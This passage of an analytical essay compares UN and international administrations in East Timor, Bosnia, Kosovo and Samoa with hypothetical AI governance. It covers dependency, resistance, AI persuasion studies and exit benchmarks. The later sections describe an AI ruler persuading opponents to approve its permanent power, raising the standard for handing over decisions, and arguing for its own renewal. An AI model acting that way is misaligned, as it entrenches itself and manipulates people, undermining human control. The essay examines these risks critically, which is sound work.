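Four years after independence, the new state nearly collapsed. Soldiers from the west complained that eastern officers discriminated against them, and in March 2006 the army dismissed 591 of them, almost half its strength. In April and May soldiers, police and armed civilians fought one another, mostly in the capital, and killed more than 30 people. More than a tenth of the population fled their homes, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2006). The prime minister resigned and foreign troops returned.

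People disagree about how much of this was the UN's fault. A UN commission of inquiry (2006) mainly blamed frail state institutions and a weak rule of law, but did not settle who was responsible for the institutions' frailty. *Situational Ignorance* argues that the UN was passive in creating the army and failed to develop the police adequately. The International Crisis Group stresses old political splits and the role of the interior minister, Rogerio Lobato, who built police units that were effectively a private force. Simangan (2017) blames superficial local involvement and divisions among Timorese leaders.

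Lobato was responsible for his own conduct, and no administration could have removed rivalries that went back decades. But the mission had reserved the police and justice portfolios for foreigners until 2001, so Timorese politicians had little practice running the institutions that failed. Magill's *UN's 'eagle of liberty' more like a dodo* argues instead that UN peacekeepers left about ten years too soon. Staying longer might have kept the peace, but it would have helped the Timorese learn to govern only if the mission had let them do more of the governing.

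### Why local politicians stop compromising

Outside rule can also weaken politicians who do have power, by giving them a reason not to use it. Suppose two coalition parties have to agree to close a bankrupt state steelworks. Closing it is worth 3 points to each party, because the savings will pay for things their voters want, but each party loses 2 points in votes if it agrees to the closure. Each therefore gains 1 point from a compromise and nothing from deadlock, so they compromise.

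If the parties don't close the works but an outsider does, each party gets the 3 points and can blame the outsider. If the outsider steps in with probability *p*, deadlock is worth 3*p* on average, which is more than compromise is worth when *p* is above one third. In general, if a party gains *b* from the reform and loses *c* by agreeing to it, compromise is better for that party only when *p* is less than 1 − *c*/*b*.

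According to *Travails of the European Raj* (Knaus and Martin, 2003), moderate parties that foreign governments had supported were in a position to take power in Bosnia after the election of November 2000. Key parties among them said they would form a government only if the High Representative took charge of some of the most controversial social and economic policies. One party also wrote that he must penalise anyone who obstructed change. An official in his office complained that local parties were trying to "instrumentalise us against their opponents".

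Two years later the High Representative, Paddy Ashdown, told parliament, "The less you reform, the more I will have to." He meant to spur action, but a party that wanted a reform without the blame could take this as an offer to impose it for them.

Knaus and Martin also describe how the office expanded its use of the Bonn powers, first against threats to the peace, then against nationalist parties, and later against corruption and inefficient courts. The office imposed an average of four decisions a month under Carlos Westendorp and about 14 under Ashdown. This is a clear case of what Ford and Oppenheim call authority creep. Knaus and Martin compare the result to British rule in India. They accept emergency powers, but only against concrete threats and only if someone other than the ruler enforces the limits.

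Their article drew several replies. Perry (2003), in *Bosnia, an Intellectual Raj*, argues that the lack of protest suggests most Bosnians tacitly agreed with the imposed laws and dismissals. Many probably did, but people who have come to rely on an outsider would also stay quiet. Bieber (2003), in *Far From Raj*, wants the High Representative to prompt Bosnian institutions to make reforms and help them do it, which would keep up outside pressure but leave the decisions to Bosnians. Transitions Online's *Dubious Democracy by Fiat* points out that Bosnians were absent from the debate.

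Bosnian politicians were already obstructing the peace agreement before the High Representative gained the power to impose laws in 1997. They also did not reliably start compromising when later High Representatives used this power less. But the power still existed, so a party could always hope that the next High Representative would step in. Dependency may therefore explain why the deadlock lasted, but it cannot explain how it began.

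The loss of local capacity also threatens the main justification for temporary rule. Knoll argues that an international administration's legitimacy rests on gradually handing power to local institutions, much as a guardian's powers shrink while a child grows up. Knoll means legitimacy in the eyes of an audience, so the argument does not establish a right to rule. But even this perceived legitimacy is at risk, because the handover can stall if the administration waits for local people to develop abilities they can acquire only by governing.

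### Whether an AI would have the same effect

A well-aligned AI could make deadlock more attractive than Ashdown did, because politicians could count on it to intervene and do the job well. If its plan for the steelworks were worth 4 points to each party instead of 3, each would do better from deadlock than from compromise once *p* was above one quarter.

The AI could promise to stay out, but if the parties' quarrel left nurses unpaid, a ruler that cared about the nurses would be tempted to pay them, and the parties would know this. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma, after a 1975 essay by James Buchanan. A ruler that cared less could more credibly promise to let the coalition fail. Better motives would have spared Nauru its mines, but they make this problem worse unless something outside the AI's control limits when it may intervene.

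Individuals can also lose skills, or fail to gain them, when they rely on AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop.

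In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without one. Participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better than those who had it do the work for them.

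Neither study involved politicians. A finance official who stops drafting budgets may well lose the skill in the same way, but a parliament's ability to govern also depends on its members' relationships, including their knowledge of which opponents keep their word. Members gain that knowledge by bargaining, and they would have little reason to bargain if an AI made the decisions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI seizing power. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition still pushes institutions to replace people, since a firm or state that keeps using slower human labour may fall behind. Losses of influence in one area then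 spread to others, for instance when people without wages have less money to support a political campaign.

This forecast is based on incentives, and people might instead use AI to strengthen their control over institutions. A well-aligned AI that governed could also restrain the competition, and it would keep caring for people who were no longer useful. Those people might live well, but they would have lost the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

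### An AI that teaches

Defenders of AI rule can reply that an AI could teach a new government better than anyone has before. It could train every judge individually, in her own language, and explain a budget to a village council as often as the council liked. East Timor's health division shows that outsiders can work alongside local professionals instead of replacing them.

Experiments with students give this reply some support. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested two versions of an AI maths tutor on nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice sessions than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely removed the harm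 in the exam, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had never had AI.

Governing is also harder to practise than algebra, because a learner's mistakes affect other people. The UN hoped that East Timor's National Council would let politicians learn democracy by practising it, but gave the council few resources and kept a veto. A governing AI could easily give a similar council enough resources. Giving up the veto would be harder, because some of the council's budgets would be worse than the AI's own, and people would have to live with them for a year.

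## Resistance and what it shows

People who have no veto over a ruler can still resist. Suppose a foreign administrator orders a town to replace its old school with a new one. The parents can obey while petitioning her to change her mind. They can withhold their cooperation by keeping their children at home and not paying the school tax. The town council can defy her through the law by passing a by-law that keeps the old school open. Or a crowd can burn down the new school. People under outside rule have tried all four kinds of resistance.

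### From petitions to riots

George Richardson, a general, became New Zealand's administrator in Western Samoa in 1923. He improved health care and was sure he knew what Samoans needed. He also banished chiefs from their villages, took away their titles and wanted to divide communal land into individual plots. Samoans first resisted with petitions. An opposition movement called the Mau formed in 1926 and 1927 and organised the petition of nearly 8,000 Samoans that the League rejected in 1928. Its supporters also stopped paying taxes and kept their children out of government schools. In December 1929 New Zealand police fired on a Mau procession in the capital, Apia, and killed up to eleven Samoans, including the high chief Tupua Tamasese Lealofi III. A constable also died.

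Vetëvendosje ("self-determination"), a movement co-founded by the activist Albin Kurti, was the main organiser of non-cooperation in Kosovo. It rejected the UN mission's authority, stayed out of elections until 2010 and painted "No negotiations" on walls across the territory. On 10 February 2007 it led several thousand people through Pristina to protest against a UN envoy's plan for independence under foreign supervision. The plan would have let a new international official annul laws and dismiss officials, much as the High Representative could in Bosnia. Romanian officers serving with the UN police fired rubber bullets into the crowd and killed two men, Mon Balaj and Arben Xheladini. The officers left Kosovo soon afterwards, and nobody stood trial for the deaths.

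Milorad Dodik used the law to defy Bosnia's High Representative. Western governments had backed him as a moderate when he first became prime minister of Republika Srpska in 1998. By 2023 he was its president, and he signed laws that the High Representative, Christian Schmidt, had already annulled. Babel's *Dodik lost his appeal* explains that these laws would have kept decisions by Schmidt and Bosnia's Constitutional Court from taking effect in Republika Srpska. In February 2025 a court convicted Dodik of a crime that Schmidt had created by decree. It sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from politics for six years, according to JURIST's *Bosnian Serb leader Milorad Dodik sentenced to prison for defying international official* (2025).

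Dodik lost his appeal in August 2025. International IDEA's *Republika Srpska president rejects mandate removal, calls referendum challenging decision* (2025) reports that the court converted his prison term into a fine of about €18,700 and that the election commission removed him from office. Republika Srpska's assembly called a referendum for 25 October on whether citizens accepted the removal, according to JURIST's *Republika Srpska’s legislature calls referendum to keep Dodik in power* (2025). But a week before the vote, the assembly cancelled it and repealed the disputed laws. DW called this Dodik's "complete capitulation". At the end of October, the United States lifted its sanctions on him.

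Schmidt resigned in May 2026 after pressure from the US government, according to MIA's *High Representative Christian Schmidt leaving Bosnia, says German paper* (2026). Dodik could not stand in the general election that October, but his party remained strong in Republika Srpska, as Népszava's *Milorad Dodik a háttérből is győzött, a megosztottságot erősítette a bosznia-hercegovinai választás* (2026) reports. In November he spoke out again, demanding that the decisions imposed by the High Representatives be withdrawn and that foreign judges leave the Constitutional Court, according to Glas Srpske's *Milorad Dodik* (2026).

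The worst violence against an international administration's authority came in Kosovo on 17 and 18 March 2004. Three Albanian boys had drowned in the river Ibar, and local media reported that Serbs had chased them into it. UN investigators later found no evidence for this. About 50,000 people rioted across Kosovo. Nineteen people died, 11 of them Albanians and 8 Serbs, and more than 900 were injured, including international police officers and soldiers. The rioters drove about 4,100 people, mostly Serbs and Roma, from their homes and burned hundreds of houses and about thirty Orthodox churches.

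Before the riots, the UN refused to discuss independence until Kosovo met a long list of standards for good government. Afterwards it dropped this condition, and talks on Kosovo's status began in 2006. The UN had good reasons for the change, but the change also gave people grounds to think that violence worked better than petitions.

### A warning, or leaders protecting themselves

Resistance can be read as evidence that a ruler is illegitimate and is making errors he cannot see. People seldom risk their jobs or their lives over nothing, and they know things about their own lives that no administrator does. Richardson could count the patients his clinics treated, but he couldn't learn from those figures what losing a chief meant to a village.

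Resistance is direct evidence only about sociological legitimacy. It shows that some people reject the ruler, though they may be wrong to. In the 1950s, many white Americans in the South resisted court orders to admit black children to white schools. Their resistance was sincere and locally popular, but it didn't make the orders unjust.

On the other reading, resistance comes from leaders who lose from reform, so it is weak evidence of what the public thinks. Political scientists call such leaders spoilers. Suppose an administrator abolishes a permit office from which party leaders have been taking bribes. The leaders are 90 per cent likely to protest if the public dislikes the change and 80 per cent likely if the public likes it. Someone who began by thinking public dislike and approval equally likely should, after the protest, put the chance of dislike at only about 53 per cent. Suppose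 instead that thousands of shopkeepers close for a week and lose the income. If that is 40 per cent likely when the public dislikes the change and 5 per cent likely when it doesn't, the same person should put the chance of dislike at about 89 per cent.

A leader can be right to complain even if his motives are selfish. Dodik had personal reasons to object to a foreign official whose decisions no court could review, but the Venice Commission, which had no such reasons, had also objected to the lack of review.

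### Samoa and Republika Srpska

Several kinds of evidence can help separate the two readings. Polls are the most direct, if people can answer them safely. It also matters who takes part in the resistance, what they risk or lose by it, whether they demand something for the public or for their leaders, and whether they carry on after the leaders have gone.

Richardson believed the second reading. He blamed the unrest on Olaf Nelson and other traders, whose profits would suffer if the government sold Samoa's copra (dried coconut) directly. But Samoa had only about 40,000 inhabitants, so 8,000 signatures probably represented most of its adult men. Villagers who sold copra had no obvious reason to protect the traders' profits, and they had grievances of their own, including the influenza epidemic of 1918, which killed about a fifth of the population after New Zealand's administration let an infected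 ship land its passengers. The movement demanded "Samoa for the Samoans", and it continued after New Zealand exiled Nelson and after the police killed Tamasese. When the men hid in the bush, Samoan women kept it going. A new government in New Zealand recognised the Mau in 1936, and Samoa became independent in 1962.

This evidence strongly supports the first reading. Even an administrator who had quarantined the ship and left the chiefs alone could not have met the demand for self-government by governing well.

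The evidence from Republika Srpska is mixed. At first the second reading fits better. Dodik was defending his own job, the planned referendum was about his own removal, and he gave way shortly before the United States lifted its sanctions on him. Yet his party's candidate narrowly won the election to replace him in November 2025. After the general election of October 2026, Slobodna Bosna's *'TRI HILJADE ČUDA NIJE BILO DOVOLJNO DA 'OTRESE' DODIKA I SNSD'* (2026) described the opposition in Republika Srpska as marginalized. Dodik claimed to have won two-thirds of the seats in its assembly, according to *Додик* (2026) from Sputnik Србија, a Russian state outlet.

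Many voters were therefore at least willing to support a party that defied the High Representative. They may have done so because they feared the other ethnic groups, or because the party controls public jobs. Turnout across Bosnia was only 42 per cent, a record low according to *Wahlen in Bosnien und Herzegowina* (Rathfelder, 2026). Dodik also does not represent the whole country. *Ukidanje, selidba ili podrška?* (Katić) reports that some Bosnian parties support the High Representative's office, while others would move it to Brussels or reject it.

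A good poll in Republika Srpska would have separate questions on whether people liked a particular decision and whether a foreigner should have made it. People who answered yes to the first and no to the second would be objecting to the ruler rather than the policy, so a more competent ruler could not win them over with better policies.

### When nobody can resist

A ruler can learn from resistance only if people are able to resist. New Zealand needed Samoans to pay taxes and run their villages, so it noticed when they stopped. An AI that needed nobody's cooperation might not notice if people stopped cooperating, and it could defeat any riot. It would then learn very little from a year without protests, because people might be content or might have decided that protest was pointless. Dodik's demands a year after his retreat in October 2025 showed that he had retreated because he was weak,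 not because he had changed his mind.

A well-aligned AI would want to know about its mistakes, so it might protect the right to strike and invite objections, but it would still have to interpret the strikes and objections that followed. Richardson thought agitators had misled the Samoans, and an AI that understood psychology far better could reach the same conclusion about its own critics. It would probably be right more often than he was. But a ruler that has correctly dismissed its critics many times may find it harder to recognise when a critic is right.

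### How well AI persuades

An AI might also persuade people not to want to resist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

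| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

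The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it provides. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached ones. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits and 37 without them. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. But among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

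Covert persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

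Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly finds no evidence that AI's success in experiments has carried over to real politics. A governing AI, however, could require people to have such a conversation each time they filed a tax return or claimed benefits, and could repeat it whenever the effect wore off.

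An AI might not need to repeat its persuasion. Suppose 60 per cent of voters oppose giving an AI permanent power, and it talks to all of these opponents just before a referendum. If it converted 48 per cent of them and kept its existing supporters, the Yes vote would be about 69 per cent. Views on permanent AI rule may be harder to change than views on the policies in the experiments. But even if most of the converts returned to their old opinion within a year, they could not reverse the result.

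Warnings may help, depending on what they contain. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy issues. A simple label made little difference, but telling people that the chatbot meant to persuade them, and showing them its exact instructions, reduced persuasion on every issue. In *Just the Facts* (2026), on conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. The results may differ because the first experiment disclosed the instructions or because the topics were different.

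An AI may also persuade people more easily because they think it will not listen to them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which every participant debated with an AI but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they thought it couldn't change its mind, and it persuaded them more. If this carries over to politics, people who believe they cannot influence an AI ruler may come to agree with it partly for that reason.

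### Williams on support that a ruler produces

Suppose nearly everyone living under an AI tells pollsters they are happy with it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gives a reason not to take this at face value. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams 2005) starts from the axiom that power does not justify itself. A state that claims authority over people, and does not merely overpower them, owes each of them a justification. Their acceptance would normally suggest that it had given one. But people can be "drilled by coercive power itself into accepting its exercise", so Williams adds what he calls the critical theory principle, under which acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power in question produced that acceptance. For example, a dictator who has jailed his critics for twenty years cannot cite the lack of criticism as support.

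Williams admits it is hard to say what "produced by" means. If an AI raises taxes and builds good hospitals that make it popular, its power has helped to cause its popularity. But if that were enough to disqualify people's support, no government could ever earn any. At the other extreme, an AI that drugged the water supply to keep everyone cheerful would clearly have produced their acceptance in the wrong way.

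Persuasion falls between these cases. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By this standard, an AI that argued openly and truthfully would not be manipulative. But someone given 37 claims in 15 minutes has little chance to inspect them, so even an honest AI could win agreement more through speed than through its reasons.

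In an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. A woman who supports the AI because her father's operation went well would probably still support it after learning that this was the reason. If she then found out that the AI had kept reports of failed operations out of the news, she might change her mind. The test is hard to apply if the AI also explains to her where her beliefs came from.

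Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle is a standard for how people form beliefs, and so conflicts with Williams's broader aim of deriving political standards from politics itself. This is a problem for Williams's theory, but people who reject the rest of the theory can still accept the principle.

A stronger objection from defenders of AI rule is that democracies also teach children to approve of democracy. The principle applies to democracies too, and some patriotic schooling probably fails it. But citizens of a democracy can usually hear from opposition parties, foreign newspapers and relatives who think the system is a fraud. A government that has to tolerate these sources has less control over what people come to believe.

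Under this principle, contentment that the AI produced is not evidence that its rule is legitimate, but it isn't evidence that the rule is illegitimate either. People are also no less happy because the AI caused their contentment. An AI that wanted their support to count as evidence of legitimacy would have to leave them sources of information it did not control, including some it was sure were mistaken, and let them organise against it. This would be risky, because some of them might believe bad arguments, and a ruler that cared about them would have a kind reason to prevent that.

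## Ending the administration

People who organise against an outside ruler usually want it to leave. Exit here means ending an administration and returning its powers to the population, as distinct from each subject's freedom to move elsewhere. A dentist who moves from Sarajevo to Vienna no longer lives under the High Representative, but her neighbours still do, and their country has lost a dentist.

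Temporary rule can end on a set date or when the territory meets a benchmark. Suppose a foreign administrator takes over a district in January 2030. If her mandate sets an end date of January 2033, she leaves then, whatever state the courts are in. If it sets a benchmark instead, she leaves once the courts decide nine out of ten cases within a year, however long they take to reach that rate. The benchmark looks more responsible because her departure depends on what residents need.

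But somebody has to judge whether the district has met the benchmark, and this is usually the ruler or the governments that appointed it. A dishonest ruler can hold on to power by repeatedly judging that the district has fallen short. An honest one is also likely to stay too long. If she leaves and fighting breaks out, people will die and she will be blamed. If she stays three years longer than necessary, hardly anyone will notice, since nobody can see how the district would have managed alone. Even when the courts are working well, she can't be sure they would do so without her.

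An AI with better motives would have the same bias. The more it cared about the people who might die, the more certain it would want to be before it left. Better knowledge would help more, because an AI might predict the risk of fighting quite accurately. But residents would have to trust its forecast, and the only real test would be to let them govern.

### Readiness before and after 1960

The League of Nations used a benchmark to decide when a mandate should end. Mandates covered peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves", so someone had to decide when they were able. In 1931 the Permanent Mandates Commission listed what a territory needed for independence, including a settled government, enough money, equal justice for everyone and the strength to keep the peace. Britain, which held the mandate for Iraq, assured the Commission that Iraq was ready and accepted moral responsibility if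 Iraq proved not to be. A treaty also let Britain keep air bases in Iraq after independence.

Iraq joined the League of Nations in October 1932. The following August, Iraqi soldiers massacred Assyrians, a Christian minority, in and around the village of Simele. A ruler that decides when a country is ready to govern itself can therefore also leave too early, if leaving suits it.

In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared in Resolution 1514 that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying ...". Eighty-nine states voted for the resolution, none voted against it, and nine abstained, including Britain, France and the United States.

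Resolution 1514 seems to rule out even sincere appeals to unreadiness. The word "pretext" could mean that only dishonest appeals are barred, which would leave room for a well-aligned AI's honest ones. But the resolution also requires the transfer of all powers "without any conditions or reservations", and a test of readiness is a condition. The transfer must follow the people's freely expressed wishes, so they decide how long they need help, a decision Article 22 had left to outsiders. A population that feels unready can presumably ask the outsiders to stay.

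### East Timor and Kosovo

In October 1999 the Security Council gave the UN mission in East Timor a mandate that would expire on 31 January 2001 unless the Council renewed it. The Council extended it twice, the second time only until 20 May 2002, the date that East Timor's newly elected assembly had proposed for independence. The UN handed over power on schedule.

The new state was far from ready, and foreign troops returned during the violence of 2006. But they came at the government's request, and Timorese politicians continued to make the country's laws.

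For Kosovo the Council chose the opposite default. It set up the mission for twelve months, to continue after that "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Any of the five permanent members can veto a decision to end the mission, so Russia, which does not recognise Kosovo as a state, can keep it open by itself.

In 2002 Michael Steiner, then head of the UN mission in Kosovo, announced a policy of "standards before status", under which Kosovo had to meet a list of standards before the UN would discuss independence. The standards covered matters such as the courts, freedom of movement and the treatment of minorities, and the UN assessed whether Kosovo had met them. The UN still controlled the police and the courts, so it was judging Kosovo's elected politicians partly on work that they were not allowed to do. It also judged them on dialogue with Belgrade, which Belgrade could refuse.

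The policy ended after the riots of March 2004. In October 2005 the UN envoy Kai Eide reported that progress on the standards was uneven and recommended starting talks on status anyway. By June 2006 the standards and status were being pursued together. Werner Wnendt headed the Kosovo mission of the OSCE, a European security organisation. In *Report of the Head of the OSCE Mission in Kosovo* (2006), he told the organisation's member states that the standards were back at the top of the political agenda and that status talks would begin in July.

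Kosovo declared independence in February 2008 without the UN Security Council's approval. Its own government and a European mission took over most of the UN mission's work, but the UN mission was still open seventeen years later. A separate international office, which could annul Kosovo's laws, supervised the new state until September 2012. It closed after the governments behind it decided that Kosovo had carried out the agreed reforms. So outsiders who judge whether a population is ready to govern itself do sometimes decide that it is, although these governments had already recognised Kosovo and wanted it to succeed.

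### Bosnia's disappearing deadline

Bosnia's High Representative once had a closing date. In the Peace Implementation Council's *Towards Ownership* (2006), the Council's Steering Board announced that his office would start preparing at once to close on 30 June 2007. Christian Schwarz-Schilling, then High Representative, stood outside the building with the Board's diplomats and told reporters that "we have decided to close the Office", according to OHR's *High Representative’s statement following the meeting of the Peace Implementation Council* (2006). (OHR is the office's usual abbreviation.)

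But the Board had reserved the right to review the decision to close in early 2007, in the light of the situation in Bosnia "and the region". Bosnians could therefore have done everything the Board wanted and still lost the closure date because of trouble in Kosovo. In February 2007 the Board considered the High Representative's assessment and decided not to confirm the closure. The Peace Implementation Council's *Maintaining Progress* (2007) gives a new target of 30 June 2008, from which Russia dissented.

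A year later the Board dropped the date altogether. The Peace Implementation Council (2008) replaced it with five objectives and two conditions, usually called "5+2". Bosnia's authorities had to:

- divide state property between the state and lower levels of government
- settle who owned defence property
- complete the Brčko award
- put public finances on a sustainable footing
- entrench the rule of law, shown by two justice strategies and a law on aliens and asylum
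- sign an association agreement with the European Union
- obtain "a positive assessment of the situation" from the Steering Board, based on full compliance with the Dayton agreement.

One of the seven requirements for ending international supervision of Bosnia was a positive assessment by the Steering Board. Unlike the passage of an asylum law, which anyone can check, this depended on the Board's own judgment, so Bosnia could meet the other six requirements and remain under supervision for as long as the Board was dissatisfied. The Board adopted the declaration setting these requirements unanimously, according to Agence Europe's *International community no longer sets date but conditions for closure of Office* (2008).

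The BiH Dayton Project, a website hostile to the High Representative, complains about how the office responded when Bosnian politicians reached an agreement that seemed to bring its closure nearer. By the site's account, the office said that only the Peace Implementation Council, the UN Security Council and the High Representative could determine whether Bosnia had met the conditions. The complaint is nonetheless consistent with the 2008 declaration.

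By 2011 Bosnia had signed the EU agreement and met three of the five objectives, but not the two about property. OHR blames chronic disagreement among the main parties, which is largely fair. But the property objectives also gave any party that wanted the High Representative to stay a reason to leave the dispute unsettled, and a single party could prevent OHR's closure by refusing to compromise.

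In 2026 the United States deadlocked with Germany, France and Britain over who should succeed Christian Schmidt as High Representative in Bosnia. Schmidt, who resigned in May, spoke of "huge and unexpected" pressure from Washington, according to BSS's *US diplomat named acting Bosnia top envoy* (2026). The United States backed an Italian diplomat, Antonio Zanardi Landi, and the Europeans backed a French one, René Troccaz. The United States wanted to keep the post for the time being but have the next High Representative hand power to Bosnian institutions. Spahic (2026), in *Europe and US clash over name*, attributes the American position to economics, saying that Washington hoped a new High Representative would resolve the property dispute and clear the way for a gas pipeline. He thinks the Europeans feared losing influence. These are a journalist's guesses about motives, but if he is right,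 neither side was mainly concerned with what Bosnians could manage by themselves.

Meanwhile, Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, has been filling the post. Milojević points out in *Privremeni šef OHR-a kao simbol dubljih podjela Zapada o BiH* that the Dayton agreement does not provide for an acting appointment, and that this one was supposed to last fifteen days. Crishock nevertheless has all the powers of a High Representative, according to Oslobođenje's *Stiglo zvanično saopštenje PIC-a* (2026).

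At the Security Council on 30 October, the US representative, Tammy Bruce, said that success for a High Representative could mean making his own job unnecessary (Dnevnik.ba's *Američka predstavnica u UN-u* (2026)). Most members nevertheless supported the office and its executive powers (Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026)). On 2 December, after another meeting of the Board, Crishock was still acting High Representative and discussing how to resolve the state property question (Sarajevo Times' *Crishock after the PIC Session* (2026)).

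Christopher Geidt, a British peer who once advised High Representative Carlos Westendorp, calls benchmarks without a timetable "a permanent probation system" in *Bosnia deserves better than permanent probation* (EUalive, 2026). He notes that the Peace Implementation Council, which oversees the High Representative, has not met at ministerial level for nearly twenty years. A senior European diplomat told him that few people in Brussels know much about Bosnia any more, and fewer care. Overseers can thus lose interest in an administration long before its powers end.

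### The case against leaving early

Geidt does not want the foreigners simply to leave, because he fears a vacuum in which entrenched interests could exploit ethnic divisions. Worse happened in the Congo, which Belgium agreed in January 1960 to make independent on 30 June. The country had fewer than thirty university graduates and no Congolese army officers. Soldiers mutinied within a week of independence, and on 11 July the province of Katanga declared that it was breaking away. UN troops were already in the Congo when the General Assembly passed Resolution 1514 that December, so the states that voted for it knew what could happen when a country became independent unprepared.

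A known end date can also help people who want to restart a war, because they only have to wait. In 1995 President Clinton told Americans that their troops would be in Bosnia for about a year. Two years later he replaced deadlines with benchmarks. NATO's force stayed until 2004, when the European Union took over, and the war did not resume.

Some people also have a personal claim on the foreign officials. Suppose a Bosniak family returned to a village in Republika Srpska because the officials had promised to protect them. If the officials leave while neighbours are still threatening to burn the house down, they break a promise the family risked their lives by trusting. They owe the family that protection even if the majority wants them to leave.

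These are good reasons for preparing an exit carefully, and sometimes for delaying it, but weaker reasons for letting the ruler decide on the delay. Belgium had governed the Congo for 52 years without training a single Congolese officer, so it was largely responsible for the country's unreadiness, and ten more years of the same rule might have changed little. An elected local assembly could ask for an extension, or a court with no stake in the administration could order one to protect a threatened minority. Outsiders can also leave in stages, as they did in Brčko, where the tribunal outlasted the supervisor.

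### How a population becomes ready

How long preparation takes depends heavily on who makes the decisions in the meantime. Suppose a population's capacity to govern itself starts at a score of 0.4, and the ruler will leave when it reaches 0.8. Each year capacity rises by 0.1 times the share of decisions that local people make, because they learn by deciding, and falls by 0.03 times the share that the ruler makes, because people lose skills they don't use. If the local share is *s*, capacity changes each year by 0.1*s* − 0.03(1 − *s*).

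| Local share of decisions | Yearly change in capacity | Years until exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.100 | 4 |
| 0.8 | +0.074 | about 5.4 |
| 0.5 | +0.035 | about 11.4 |
| 0.3 | +0.009 | about 44 |
| 0.2 | −0.004 | never |

The break-even share is 0.03/0.13, or about 0.23. If a ruler leaves local people less than this, it may wait forever for them to become ready, even if it sincerely wants them to.

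A cautious ruler might match the local share of decisions to the population's capacity, so that a population at 0.4 makes 40 per cent of the decisions and gets more as it improves. That population would reach 0.8 after about ten years. A population that started at 0.2 would make only 20 per cent of the decisions, which is below the break-even share, so its capacity would fall from the beginning. The rule would therefore permanently exclude the people who seemed least ready.

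So far the bar has stayed at 0.8. It would move if the ruler would leave only when the population governed as well as the ruler did, and the ruler kept improving, as an AI might. If the ruler's ability starts at 0.8 and rises by 0.1 a year, a population with a local share of 0.8 improves by only 0.074 a year, and the gap between them grows from 0.4 to 0.66 in ten years. Even if the population took every decision itself, it would improve only as fast as the ruler and would always be 0.4 behind.

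A better reason to raise the standard would be that new technology had made the country itself harder to govern. The capacity it needed might then rise by, say, 0.02 a year. With a local share of 0.8, the administration would end after about 7.4 years instead of 5.4. A population can eventually meet a standard based on how hard the country is to govern, as long as its own capacity rises faster than the standard.

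The numbers are invented, and real learning is less regular. The model also leaves out the harm that beginners do while they learn, which could be serious if they are running hospitals. An AI might estimate the break-even share much better than any UN official and hand over decisions accordingly. Somebody else would still have to set the standard for handing over decisions, because a ruler that sets the standard can also raise it to stay in power.

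### Making an AI's authority reversible

A country that gives an AI governing power can put an end date in the law. If parliament lets an AI set hospital budgets until 2032, the power lapses that year unless members vote to renew it. Without an end date, the AI keeps the power until a majority votes to revoke it.

Bosnia has had international mandates both with and without an expiry date. The Security Council renewed the mandate of the EU's military mission for another year on 30 October 2026, Glas Slavonije reported, while the High Representative's powers continue without renewal. Even with an expiry date on the mission, European troops have been there since 2004. The date gives the Council a regular chance to end the mission but doesn't make it likely to do so. An AI that could argue well for its own renewal would probably win most renewal votes.

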